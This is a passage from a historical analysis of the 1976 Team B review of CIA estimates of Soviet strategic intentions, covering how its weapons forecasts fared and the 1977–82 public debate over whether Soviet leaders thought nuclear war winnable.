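Team B then argued that analysts need a view of the adversary's purposes, because a count of silos means nothing until someone decides what the silos are for. An analyst who does not work out this view openly, it said, will form one without noticing and assume the adversary wants what he would want himself. The panel called this mirror-imaging and considered it perhaps the gravest flaw in the estimates. It traced the flaw to Americans' belief, as a commercial people, that peace is normal, their democratic belief in equality, and their long safety behind two oceans. It thought the analysts had therefore treated Soviet doctrine as something like campaign oratory and assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a deterrent, would relax once they had parity, would rather spend the money on consumers, and mostly reacted to American programmes.

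Team B therefore wanted analysts to give more weight to "soft" evidence, meaning doctrine, history, speeches and the nature of the Soviet system. It argued from this evidence that Russia had grown by conquest and had probably invaded others more often than others had invaded it, and that the Communist Party had taken and kept power by force. In its view, the German attack of 1941 had taught Soviet officers the danger of letting the enemy strike first. Team B believed that Soviet strategists followed Clausewitz and regarded nuclear missiles as one instrument of policy among many. It also believed that they tracked what they called the "correlation of forces", the balance of military, economic, political and psychological strength, and that their doctrine called for caution when the balance was against them and for pressing on when it favoured them. The panel concluded that Soviet caution since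 1945 had come from weakness and would fade as the weakness did.

According to the panel, Khrushchev allowed a real debate about whether nuclear weapons had made general war suicidal, and Clausewitz's followers won it by about the mid-1960s. Since then, the panel wrote, the leadership "seems to have concluded that nuclear war could be fought and won".

That sentence includes the word "seems", though people who quote it often leave it out. The panel hedged elsewhere too, saying that Soviet leaders put a high priority on a war-winning capability and "may feel that it is within their grasp". It accused the estimators of ignoring "the possibility" that the Russians believed they could win. It thought Moscow still wanted to avoid general nuclear war if at all possible, but would be ready to preempt if war appeared imminent. It gave no opinion on whether Soviet plans would succeed.

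The panel did not hedge consistently, however. In the body of the report it wrote flatly that Soviet leaders "regard nuclear war as feasible" and were taking steps to be able to win one. It said the scale of their weapons programmes left "little reasonable doubt" that they sought as much superiority as they could get. An official who read the summary and skimmed the rest would have come away with a firmer conclusion than the words "seems" and "may" justify.

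### What was sound in it

The charge of mirror-imaging was mostly fair. Team B reviewed the estimates from 1962 onwards and found American ideas in places where no Soviet evidence supported them. In the mid-1960s the estimators doubted that Soviet planners had set clear goals for their forces. They thought Moscow would avoid building as many ICBMs as the United States for fear of starting an arms race, which is how an American arms controller might have reasoned. In 1972 they wrote that the Soviet Union had concluded that clear superiority was not then feasible, but Team B could find no evidence for this in that document or any other.

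The panel was also right that deterrence and preparing to fight a war are compatible. The agencies accepted this within weeks. In the January 1977 assessment that Bush circulated, they agreed that under Soviet doctrine the best deterrent was the ability to win a war.

But the estimators could have been right about Moscow even if their reasons were poor. An analyst who assumes without evidence that Soviet leaders regard nuclear war as suicide has made a mistake of method, but he may still be right about what they believe. Team B therefore needed separate evidence for its own answer.

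### Where the reasoning failed

The panel relied for that evidence on a rule about how to read Soviet statements. It argued that Communist rulers "simply cannot say for internal consumption" things that differ much from what they mean, because lower officials treat their words as orders. When Soviet spokesmen told Westerners something different, the panel held, one could assume they were trying to influence foreign opinion. This rule gives full weight to every alarming statement made to a Soviet audience and almost none to reassurances given to foreigners.

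The first half of the rule does not fit the Soviet record well. After Malenkov's fall, the Party required officers to write confidently about victory, so their statements did not necessarily reflect their beliefs. Team B was right that such statements worked as directives, but this did not show that the people issuing them privately believed in victory, and the panel had no independent evidence that they did.

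In the second half, the panel explained away the contrary evidence. It knew that Soviet spokesmen were still saying nuclear war would be mutually destructive, but noted that they said so to Western audiences. It treated détente in the same way, as a strategy for lulling the United States, and took Soviet withdrawals in past crises as evidence of weakness. Very little that Moscow said or did in the 1970s could have counted against the conclusion. The panel did make one real prediction, that Soviet leaders would take larger risks as their forces grew. It thought this was already happening in Angola and that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

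Team B also declined to compare Soviet and American strength, and it criticised the estimators for doing so carelessly. Yet whether Soviet leaders expected to win must have depended on what they thought American submarines and bombers would do to them afterwards. The panel inferred the leaders' expectations mainly from the size of their programmes, what they told their own people, and their growing confidence abroad, but a government that only feared losing would also build many missiles.

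Panel members raised some of these doubts themselves. At the meeting of 8 September, according to the CIA minutes, Graham said that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. Vogt disagreed. He thought they would rather avoid war, and wanted forces so strong that Washington would hesitate to use nuclear weapons in defence of territory. Vogt's explanation does not require anyone in Moscow to believe in victory. At the same meeting Welch warned that the panel itself had to beware of mirror-imaging. The finished report includes both Vogt's point about political pressure and the claim about winning, but does not mention that two members had disagreed about which was the main Soviet aim.

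### The confrontation and the December estimate

The two sides met formally three times after the B Teams had finished their first drafts. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that the technical panels and the agencies' analysts had learned from each other. There was little give and take on Soviet objectives. The agencies had sent relatively junior specialists to argue with "prestigious and articulate" men, among them a Harvard professor and a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The committee called this a needless mismatch and blamed the agencies for it. The mismatch also makes the debate poor evidence of who was right, since a young technical specialist can easily lose an argument about military theory even when he is right.

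*Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* dates Team B's report to 1 December 1976 and the agencies' own estimate, NIE 11-3/8-76, to 21 December. The new estimate gave more weight to the idea that Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a committee member who sympathised with Team B, wrote that the agencies now thought the Soviets might be seeking this ability but could not be sure it would work. He complained that the estimators still measured both sides' forces by the standards of mutual assured destruction.

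The Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed services held that Moscow saw a war-winning capability as attainable, while the State Department's intelligence bureau held that Moscow had no such practical objective. By this time dissenters could set out their case in the main text as well as in footnotes. The disagreement was wide enough to prompt the separate assessment that Bush sent out in January 1977.

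Team B probably reinforced a change in the estimates that the continuing Soviet build-up had begun, and it gave the military agencies a fuller argument for what they already believed. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which introduces a reprint of excerpts, credits the panel with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, which is much less sympathetic, also finds that the panel influenced later estimates of Soviet intentions. The New York Times carried the view that the panel had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees", but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this incorrect. The shift had started earlier. The 1975 estimate, which the agencies finished before Team B existed, had already raised the "elusive question" of whether Soviet leaders were seeking some form of superiority, in a passage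 that Team B itself quoted.

### Leaks

The Team B report was top secret, and a senior official had refused to declassify it. According to CIA minutes, five team members discussed how to make it public on 2 December. Pipes suggested publishing articles that used no classified information. He also mentioned the Freedom of Information Act, but Graham thought that route was unrealistic. Wolfowitz feared that someone would leak selected passages to discredit the team, and proposed declassifying the section on Soviet objectives as a separate document.

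Accounts of the exercise reached the press, most prominently in the New York Times on 26 December, against the express instructions of Bush and Cherne. The Senate committee could not establish who was responsible, but it found the published versions garbled and one-sided. Senator Gary Hart described a "Pro-B Team leak" and saw it as part of a campaign to frighten the public into paying for new weapons. Wallop called any suggestion that the panel had benefited "pure innuendo". The minutes prove only a wish for publicity. Because of the leaks, most people first heard of Team B through a newspaper's summary of its conclusions, without the reasoning or the hedges.

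### The intelligence staff's own review

The staff who coordinated the intelligence agencies checked the panel's criticisms against estimates going back to 1960. Their draft of 14 February 1977, CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), is the most useful assessment from the time, because its authors had every reason to defend the agencies and largely did not. They went through five charges:

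| Team B's charge | The staff's verdict |
|---|---|
| Analysts neglected soft evidence | True of the later 1960s. Attention recovered in the 1970s, slowly, because skilled people had gone |
| Mirror-imaging distorted the estimates | Upheld for Soviet missile forces, and to a degree for civil defence and the burden of military spending. Rejected for some other programmes, including anti-submarine warfare |
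| Analysts studied each weapon in isolation | Valid, though officials had shown little demand for an overview |
| Estimators judged the balance of forces without supporting analysis | True of about half the recent cases they checked |
| Estimators played down the build-up to suit policy | Hard to accept |

The staff had a better explanation on the last charge. The estimators of the 1960s had looked at how long existing missile programmes had been running, how obsolete the missiles were, and what was being tested, and had inferred that the build-up would level off. They had hypotheses about why it would stop but almost no data on the limits of Soviet arms production. Analysts could make this mistake without political pressure or a belief that Russians think like Americans. Team B's long list of low forecasts is therefore weaker evidence of mirror-imaging than it appears, since some of them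 could have come from poor extrapolation.

The staff were scathing about the view Team B proposed. The Board had hoped that capable scholars might draw a documented alternative from the same evidence, but the staff wrote that Team B's alternative was "asserted, not documented". They largely agreed, however, with the panel's central complaint that the agencies did not put enough effort into understanding how Soviet leaders thought. Few analysts knew Soviet affairs well enough to study the military documents closely, and those few rarely had the time.

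### The Senate committee

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in February 1978. It approved of asking outsiders to criticise the estimates and thought Team B had made some valid points, especially on technical intelligence. But it concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome. It said the panel represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion" and had spent much of its time attacking old estimates instead of writing alternatives to parts of the new one, as agreed. The committee also found the agencies' own discussion of Soviet objectives in 1976 too brief to be useful. It recommended further outside reviews by panels of mixed opinion, and estimates that laid out the assumptions and reasoning behind each competing view.

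Three senators added their own opinions. Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. He pointed out that hawks already had a place in the process, since the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department. Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection of members. He argued that if the purpose was to find out why the estimators had gone wrong, it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them. A similar panel in 1962 would have consisted of analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in ICBMs that turned out not to exist. This is a good defence of the panel's critique of past estimates, but a weaker one of the other half of the report. The members were chosen because they had been right that Soviet forces would grow, which did not show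 any special insight into what Soviet leaders expected from a war.

The committee had examined only procedure and declined to judge whether Team B or the agencies had been right about the Soviet Union. Wallop objected that it was logically impossible to assess the estimates this way, since the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. In 1978 nobody in Washington could check an estimate of what Brezhnev privately believed, but Team B's claims about bombers, missiles and defences would be easier to check.

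## How Team B's forecasts about particular weapons turned out

Part Two of the Team B report consists of ten short papers on Soviet weapons and defences, most of them arguing that the intelligence agencies had underestimated a threat. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on the estimates at the CIA before becoming an arms negotiator, later checked many of these claims in "Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities", a chapter of *Watching the Bear*. He concluded that "virtually all" of the panel's criticisms had proved wrong. The CIA's *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces* (1989) provides a second check by comparing the agencies' own forecasts with what the Soviet Union deployed. Most of the panel's forecasts did fail, and the failures exaggerated the threat, but Garthoff's verdict is a little too sweeping. Some of the panel's claims held up, and he sometimes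 makes a claim sound firmer than it was.

### The Backfire bomber

The Backfire was a swing-wing bomber that entered service in 1974. American agencies disagreed about whether it could reach the United States, and so about whether an arms treaty should count it. In the December 1976 estimate, the CIA and the State Department put its unrefuelled range at 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles, while the Air Force put it at 5,400, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*. The CIA thought the Soviet Union meant to use it against Europe, China and ships at sea.

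Team B did not commit itself to a figure for the Backfire's range. It argued that the question no longer mattered in practice, because every Backfire seen so far had a probe for refuelling in the air, and with two refuellings the aircraft could fly well over 7,000 miles. It noted that the United States planned to use its own FB-111 against Soviet targets in this way, although the FB-111's unrefuelled radius was shorter than even the lowest estimate for the Backfire. Team B was arguing from American practice here, although it had criticised the CIA for assuming that Soviet planners thought like Americans. It admitted that the Soviet Union had no sizeable tanker fleet, and that crews had practised refuelling very little and flew fairly short missions. But it thought that Moscow could soon convert enough transport aircraft into tankers.

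The panel also expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984". The actual number was 235, according to Garthoff and the Los Angeles Times (1993). The Soviet Union had a little over 20 in operational units in 1976, so reaching 500 would have taken more than 60 new bombers a year. Production peaked at about 30 a year. Team B had seen photographs of the factory being enlarged and thought the rate might go even higher. When the head of Air Force intelligence made a similar argument, the CIA replied that the extra floor space might be for maintaining finished aircraft.

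Total production of the Backfire bomber came to just under 500, but only by the early 1990s. The Space Review puts its actual range near the bottom of the CIA's estimate. The Soviet Union did not build up its tanker fleet to support the Backfire, and later agreed not to fit the refuelling probes. It assigned the aircraft to the missions the CIA had expected.

### Finding submarines, and what silence proves

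American missile submarines at sea were very hard to attack, so a Soviet method of finding them would have mattered far more than extra bombers. In 1975 the agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had "little potential" to detect and track them in the open ocean within ten years.

Team B thought this much too confident. Navies usually find submarines by sound. Soviet acoustic technology lagged, but since the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had also spent heavily on other methods, including looking for magnetic disturbances and for the wakes that submarines leave at the surface. The agencies admitted that they knew little about the direction of this research, so Team B reasonably said that the chance of success was "not zero". It also suggested that the agencies might have taken such a firm view because they wanted to protect the American submarine missile programme.

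The panel found it puzzling that so much spending had not yet put a working system into service. It suggested as a possible explanation that the Soviet navy already had some such systems in use and would soon add others.

The panel cited substantial evidence about Soviet development of these methods. It had no evidence of a working system in the field, and it treated this lack as a possible sign that the system was hidden. Garthoff is therefore not quite right to describe the panel as alarmed by a lack of intelligence on *development*.

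Whether silence can count as evidence in this way depends on a comparison:

odds of a hidden system after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if there is a system ÷ chance of silence if there is none)

Finding no sign of a hidden system makes it more likely that the system exists only if finding no sign is more likely with the system than without it. It is hard to see how that could have been true here. If the Soviet Union had no system, American intelligence would almost certainly have seen no sign of one, apart from the occasional false alarm. If it did have one, its navy would have had to install it, train crews and send it to sea, and someone might have noticed.

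Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the Soviets have deployed a system, and an even chance that it would go undetected if they had. In 100 such cases, the system would exist in 20 and go undetected in 10 of those. The analyst would also find nothing in the 80 cases without a system, so a system would exist in only 10 of the 90 cases where nothing was found. Finding nothing should therefore lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 11 percent. Even if Soviet concealment were perfect, the estimate should stay at 20 percent rather than rise.

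The panel pointed only to a large research effort with no visible product. It did not describe a sudden silence, which would have been better grounds for suspicion. If Soviet physicists had published regularly on one detection method and then all stopped at once, an analyst could reasonably have suspected that the navy had classified the work.

The panel might have replied that its real evidence was the research, and heavy spending is a reason to start with a higher figure than 20 percent. But the lack of any sign of a working system should still have lowered that figure. A simpler explanation for an expensive programme without visible results was that the problem was very hard. The estimators had thought so all along, and in 1981 the CIA reported that Soviet defences against missile submarines were still poor, despite their high priority, because Soviet forces could not locate submarines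 in the open ocean. Garthoff confirms that the threat never arose.

### Missile accuracy

In the early 1970s the agencies had tended to underestimate the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, so the separate panel on ICBM accuracy had reason to challenge their estimates. But Garthoff found that the panel overestimated the accuracy of the two most important new missiles, the SS-18 and the SS-19.

The agencies soon made the same mistake, raising their estimates too far after Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than they had expected. In 1981 the CIA wrote that the newest Soviet weapons were more accurate than American ones. Small errors in estimating accuracy had large effects. If a missile's typical miss distance is 40 percent greater than estimated, its K factor, which measures its ability to destroy silos, is only about half what analysts think.

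The accuracy estimates affected when the agencies expected Soviet missiles to threaten Minuteman, the main American ICBM force. In 1973 they predicted 1982, and in 1978 they moved the date up to 1980–81. After revising the accuracy figures, they postponed it to the early 1990s. The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985) reported that intelligence officials now considered the SS-19 too inaccurate to endanger American silos, though the Pentagon's assessments differed. The accuracy panel had therefore overestimated Soviet accuracy, but the CIA also overestimated it for several years, even though it had more test data.

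### Missile defence and beam weapons

The 1972 ABM Treaty and its 1974 protocol limited the Soviet Union to one anti-missile site, around Moscow, with at most 100 launchers. The agencies inferred that the Soviet Union had become dissatisfied with such defences and was continuing its research mainly as a hedge in case the treaty collapsed. Team B disagreed and thought that mobile anti-missile equipment, combined with the many anti-aircraft missiles the Soviet Union already had, "could produce a significant ABM capability". It also called the scale of Soviet work on directed-energy weapons, which would destroy missiles with lasers or beams of charged particles, "difficult to overestimate".

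Garthoff replies that the panel did overestimate it, and adds that the Soviet Union never fielded a mobile anti-missile system. The panel had said only that such a system was possible, and its remark about beam weapons concerned the size of the research effort, not what the research had achieved. Still, the panel had warned of a capability that did not appear. In 1981 the CIA judged that Soviet missile defences would be largely ineffective against a large American attack. *Pentagon Report Says Soviet Spurs Its Arms Program* (Keller, 1985) reported that the Defense Department still described Soviet laser weapons as a research programme nine years after Team B. The department did so in a document that used those weapons to argue for President Reagan's space-based defences.

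The agencies' record on missile defense also fits poorly with the panel's view that they habitually understated threats. In the late 1960s they said the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 anti-missile launchers.

### Civil defence

Team B had a stronger case when it complained that the agencies had neglected civil defence. The summaries that most officials read did not mention the subject between 1966 and 1974, when a single sentence said that Soviet civil defence could not prevent "massive casualties" and economic breakdown. Satellite photographs and recent emigrants from the Soviet Union suggested a much larger programme, which the panel thought had cost the equivalent of about a billion dollars a year since 1970. In December 1976 the agencies conceded that the programme was bigger and better developed than they had understood.

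They did not accept the panel's view of what it could achieve. A Soviet manual of 1969 claimed that civil defence could hold losses to between 5 and 8 percent of the urban population, and Team B gave the Soviet goal as fewer than 10 million casualties. If the effort continued, it wrote, there was "no reason to believe" that the Soviet Union would fail. The CIA then did the calculations, and the estimate completed in March 1980 gave these figures for immediate casualties:

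| Soviet preparation | Dead and injured | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 120 million | 85 million |
| City shelters full | 100 million | 60 million |
| Shelters full and cities evacuated | 40 million | 15 million |

Even in the best case, estimated casualties were four times the Soviet goal, and the estimators had long assumed that the Soviets would need several days' warning to carry out their plans. In 1981 the CIA thought the Soviets had protection for nearly all political leaders and most key workers, but for only about 10 percent of city residents. The casualty figures came from models of a war that never happened, so nobody can say how accurate they were. But they show that the panel had accepted an official Soviet target rather easily.

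The panel also called the programme an "unmistakable clue" that Soviet leaders did not think nuclear war would destroy their society. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought it was only a prudent hedge, and building shelters was consistent with either explanation.

### Money

Until 1975 the agencies put Soviet military spending at about 6 to 8 percent of national output, similar to the American share or lower. They doubled their figures in 1976, relying partly on the word of someone who had examined the Soviet military budget for 1970 in detail. Team B took the revision as proof that the estimators had been wrong to expect economic limits on the build-up. It said Soviet strategic forces had "yet to reflect any constraining effect" of civilian needs and were unlikely to in the foreseeable future.

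The revision could equally support the opposite conclusion. Moscow was evidently willing to pay much more than the agencies had thought. But the money bought the same number of weapons, so the Soviet arms industry was less efficient than they had assumed, and each further increase would cost the rest of the economy more.

Growth in Soviet defence spending was already slowing. From 1976 the agencies believed that spending was rising by 4 to 5 percent a year, but in 1982 CIA analysts found that growth had averaged about 2 percent since 1976 and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. The agency gave the new figures to a congressional committee in 1983. The slowdown contradicts the panel's view that a lack of money would not restrain the build-up, though it does not prove that money was diverted to consumers, since technical trouble and arms control also held back some programmes.

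Team B was right that the Soviet Union gave its armed forces an extraordinary share of its national output. In 1981 the CIA put that share at more than an eighth, and Garthoff thinks even the agency's later figure of 15 to 17 percent was almost certainly too low.

### Forecasts that did better

The panel's account of the 1960s was accurate. In 1965, for example, the agencies forecast 500 to 800 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970, but the Soviet Union had 1,371 by then.

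Team B also expected a large force of SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each that could reach targets in Europe and Asia. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gains and Gaps in Strategic Forces* reports that in the mid-1980s more than 450 launchers were expected by 1987. The panel's forecast for the SS-16, a related ICBM, was much less accurate. It believed that the SS-16 programme would "continue apace" and worried that Moscow might secretly add a third stage to the SS-20 to give it intercontinental range. Garthoff found that the Soviet Union deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s.

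The panel's evidence on hardened command posts held up better. The panel reported more than 700 facilities built to withstand nuclear attack and said that U.S. intelligence estimates had barely discussed them. Later estimates described at length how the Soviet Union protected its leaders and their communications.

### The agencies' own overestimates

Team B accused the estimators of persistently guessing too low, but by then they had begun to overestimate how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its intercontinental forces. The CIA's 1989 review found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 had done so substantially. The 1975 estimate, which Team B attacked as complacent, predicted that the Soviet Union would replace over 90 percent of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 percent.

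The agencies had expected ten of the 17 weapon systems in the review to enter service earlier than they did, and only one to enter later. They had based their forecasts of deployment rates on the rapid build-up of the late 1960s, which the Soviet Union never matched again. Garthoff adds that from 1978 to 1985 even their lowest forecasts of Soviet warheads exceeded the real number. Since the overestimation began in 1974, Team B can't have started it, though the panel did little to encourage anyone to correct it.

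In a defence of Team B, the National Institute for Public Policy praises the panel for warning against studying each weapons programme in isolation. The warning was sound, but following it would have lowered the forecasts. In 1982 CIA analysts noticed that the projections for individual weapons looked reasonable but together would have required an implausible rise in spending. The head of the CIA's Soviet office tried to add a footnote about this to the 1986 estimate but failed. The CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) predicted, without this caveat, that new systems would replace nearly all Soviet intercontinental forces within about ten years.

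### From weapons to intentions

A wrong forecast about bombers does not by itself show that Team B misread the Soviet leaders. They could have believed that a nuclear war was winnable and still built only 30 Backfires a year, because they lacked the money or thought 30 was enough. Having 500 Backfires in 1984 would not have proved the panel right either, since a government worried about NATO and China might also have wanted that many.

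The forecasts do count against Team B's narrower claim that the Soviet Union was determined to gain the greatest superiority it could and that civilian needs did not hold it back. Such a government should have kept increasing its weapons purchases each year. Procurement was almost flat from 1976, which is much less likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

The errors also weaken the panel's argument for its view of Soviet intentions. Team B had urged analysts to settle what the adversary wanted before interpreting its weapons. When the evidence was ambiguous, such as a refuelling probe, a larger factory or a costly research programme with no product, the panel usually chose the interpretation that suited a leadership bent on superiority. It then cited Soviet weapons programmes as proof of Soviet intentions, although its forecasts about those programmes already assumed what the intentions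 were.

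## The public argument over Soviet doctrine, 1977 to 1982

Richard Pipes, who had led Team B, made the dispute public in July 1977 with "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", an article in *Commentary*, an American monthly of political opinion. For the next five years, officials, academics and think-tank analysts argued in print about the title's claim. They disagreed less than their tone suggests, because several of them were answering different questions.

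### Pipes's case

Pipes began by arguing that American strategy was largely the work of civilians, many of them scientists and economists, who believed that the bomb had made major war pointless and assumed that the Russians must have come to the same conclusion. In the Soviet Union, he argued, strategy belonged to professional soldiers, whose job was to work out how to win. An essay in The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, evidently by Pipes, repeated the charge against American intellectuals in February 1980, saying that they had credited nuclear weapons with "a logic obligatory on all who possessed them".

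Pipes's second premise was that Soviet theorists still accepted Clausewitz's view of war as a continuation of politics. He took this to mean that they regarded even nuclear war as a possible means to a political end.

The third was Russian history. Russians lived in a country with open frontiers and, according to the 1980 essay, had learned over centuries that a state could lose people, land and factories and still recover, as long as its government and army survived to counterattack. In 1977 Pipes put the country's losses since 1914 from wars, famine and purges at perhaps 60 million. He argued that a government with that past would not define "unacceptable damage" as Americans did.

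Pipes also thought that Moscow had settled the question deliberately. According to the 1980 essay, Soviet leaders wavered after Stalin's death and then handed the problem to committees of politicians, officers and scientists. By 1959 the committees had decided that nuclear missiles were the decisive weapons of modern war, and that winter the government made the Strategic Rocket Forces a separate service.

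From this he concluded that Soviet doctrine aimed at victory, while American doctrine aimed at deterrence. In his account, Soviet doctrine called for preemption, larger numbers of weapons, counterforce targeting, joint operations by all the services, and active and civil defence. It held that the better-prepared country could win and keep a working society. The 1980 essay compared American faith in retaliation to French faith in the Maginot Line, the frontier fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940.

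The essay's argument is weakest on the decision of the 1950s. It concedes that "we know little" about the discussions, so it has to infer their conclusion from the new rocket service and from what officers wrote afterwards. But a government that only wanted to be sure of retaliating would also have put its missiles under one command.

His argument about preemption was better. He thought the side that fired late might lose its army's ability to fight at all, much as a country that mobilised late in 1914 risked losing at the outset. Soviet leaders would therefore preempt as soon as they decided war was unavoidable. They would never really decide separately to use nuclear weapons, because that would follow from the decision to go to war.

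### What Pipes did and did not claim

Pipes thought time was short. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that he told students in October 1977 that the Soviet Union would be ahead in almost every aspect of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982. Some readers understandably thought he was predicting a war.

George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had helped build the first atomic bomb, was one of them. He wrote in The New York Review of Books in March 1979 that Pipes and others like him suggested Moscow might well be planning a war and seemed confident of winning it. In an angry letter to the magazine, Pipes denied both charges. He said the Soviet leadership did not want war, but prudently assumed that one might happen and that nuclear weapons would decide it. It was therefore preparing to come through with "the least possible losses" and its political system intact, "i.e. 'victorious.'"

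This is a much weaker sense of victory than most people would take from the 1977 article's title. The letter and the title don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can think victory possible without being confident of it. But the letter mostly defends the claim that Moscow would fight for the best outcome it could get, while the title suggests that Moscow expected a good one.

### Victory on conditions

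Joseph Douglass and Amoretta Hoeber, two American defence analysts, went further in *Soviet Strategy for Nuclear War* (1979). They argued that Soviet strategists were convinced a nuclear war could be won and had set out in detail the conditions for winning it. According to *Soviet Realism* (1981), Reason's review of the book, the underlying logic was that if a nuclear war can be fought at all, it can be fought to win. The review lists conciliation, deception and surprise among the assets that such a strategy would use. Under this strategy, negotiations could keep the West unprepared while Moscow accumulated weapons.

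Planners who took victory seriously would likely set conditions for it, and these conditions make the claim more precise. But they also leave open the possibility of defeat. Sokolovsky's group wrote that victory required massed strikes and a quick result, which is not the same as saying that the Soviet Union could achieve them. Soviet manuals also tended to assume that the Soviet side would choose the time, place and scale of the nuclear exchange, although NATO had its own weapons and plans.

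In *Implications of Soviet Strategy* (Harvard International Review, March 1980), Rebecca Strode explained why Moscow might want the ability to win a nuclear war without wanting to fight one. She argued that a country able to win an all-out nuclear exchange has the advantage in any smaller conflict, because it can escalate and expect its opponent to back down. The same superiority would bring diplomatic gains in peacetime. If she was right, the Soviet build-up could be dangerous even if nobody in Moscow meant to fire a missile. But the threat would work only if both governments believed that one of them could win, and American leaders who expected a Soviet city to be destroyed for every American one would have little reason to give way.

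### Garthoff's reply

Raymond Garthoff, the former CIA estimator and arms negotiator, published the main case against Pipes in the journal *International Security* in 1978. In "Mutual Deterrence and Strategic Arms Limitation in Soviet Policy", he argued that since the late 1960s Soviet political and military leaders had accepted that each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, and had therefore negotiated seriously in SALT.

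Much of Garthoff's evidence came from *Military Thought*, a restricted journal that Pipes could not easily dismiss as propaganda for foreigners. One passage that supports Garthoff's view is from November 1967, when Marshal Nikolai Krylov, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces, wrote that an aggressor could no longer destroy a country's missiles by surprise. The country would launch them while the attacking missiles were still in flight, which is known as launch under attack. Krylov was writing about an attack on the Soviet Union, but the same reasoning would apply to a Soviet attack on the United States, which had good warning systems.

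Garthoff thought that Soviet officers were still preparing to fight. He relied on the Soviet distinction between the political and military-technical sides of doctrine. On this view, the texts about winning were real instructions, but they applied only if the main policy, preventing nuclear war, failed.

The restricted journal could not settle the matter by itself, because it contained both articles on how to fight a nuclear war and articles on why attacking would not work. Conclusions depended heavily on which passages a writer chose. Douglass and Hoeber, who also knew the journal well, compiled a selection of its articles from 1963 to 1973 for the US Air Force. Garthoff later had a complete file of it. In *Deterrence and the Revolution in Soviet Military Doctrine*, Garthoff (1990) still held that Moscow accepted mutual deterrence, but only as a necessary interim safeguard, because Soviet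 leaders had no better choice.

Garthoff and Pipes argued directly in the autumn of 1982 in *Strategic Review*, a defence policy quarterly. Pipes was then on President Reagan's National Security Council staff. Neither persuaded the other. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986*, from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Pipes still maintained that everything the Soviets built after reaching parity in 1969 was meant to achieve superiority. He agreed that they did not want a war, but added that Hitler had not wanted one either, because an aggressor would rather its victims gave in.

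Garthoff and Pipes disagreed more sharply about Clausewitz than about missile numbers. Garthoff took the Soviet formula as a statement about how wars arise, while Pipes took it as a statement about their purpose. Clausewitz's own view is awkward for Pipes. An essay in The New York Review of Books pointed out that Clausewitz thought war was rational only to the extent that it served a political purpose. Someone who agreed with him and expected nuclear war to destroy everything a government could want from it would conclude that the government should not fight one.

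### Avoiding a war and preparing to fight it

Several writers did not accept that Soviet leaders must either expect to win a nuclear war or think about it as American leaders did. Fritz Ermarth largely agreed with Pipes about why Americans had misunderstood Soviet strategy. In *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, he argued that they treated strategy like a natural science, whose findings are the same in every country, when it is more like politics. But he explained the Soviet commitment to victory differently from Pipes, arguing that the Soviet system "had to believe" in some form of survival and victory because otherwise it would have to accept that a doomed opponent with the right technology could derail history. Soviet writers also feared that disbelief would make the armed forces defeatist.

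Ermarth also saw a practical reason. Nuclear war with the United States was a real danger, and the Soviet state was unwilling to give up its traditional duty to defend itself. He found this quite reasonable. He thought that in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union was far behind, its official belief in victory had been mainly an ideological requirement rather than a military calculation. By 1978, in his view, more missiles and better defences had made victory more plausible.

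Stanley Sienkiewicz, an American official, also argued in "SALT and Soviet Nuclear Doctrine" (*International Security*, spring 1978) that Moscow wanted to avoid a nuclear war while preparing to fight one.

The RAND analyst Benjamin Lambeth (1978) described both camps fairly in *How to Think About Soviet Military Doctrine*, a paper for a Harvard seminar. One school believed the Soviets meant what they wrote, while the other dismissed doctrine as the work of generals. The second school thought that bureaucratic politics, the momentum of existing programmes and reactions to foreign threats shaped the Soviet arsenal, and that doctrine was partly a wish list for budget fights. Its members cited the ABM Treaty and Soviet caution in crises as evidence that the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, accepted mutual deterrence.

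Lambeth thought there was some truth in both views. Soviet doctrine held that "some recognizable form of victory is theoretically attainable" through initiative, surprise and shock. But its central idea was that the ability to fight a war was the best deterrent. Soviet planners did not want their country's survival to depend on American good will, and they had no equivalent of the American idea that at some point a country has enough weapons. Lambeth doubted, however, that they would pursue superiority whatever the consequences. They knew that pushing too hard for it might provoke an American build-up and leave them worse off.

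Lambeth also doubted that doctrine would determine what happened in a real crisis. He argued that it did not bind the political leaders, conservative men who would feel a strong pull towards caution. In a later study, *Risk and Uncertainty in Soviet Deliberations About War*, Lambeth (1981) drew on past crises and on Soviet writing about training and managing troops. He found uncertainties and inadequacies that made the more ominous parts of the doctrine look less alarming. A Soviet leader who knew about such problems in his own forces would have had reason to distrust a plan that needed everything to work at once.

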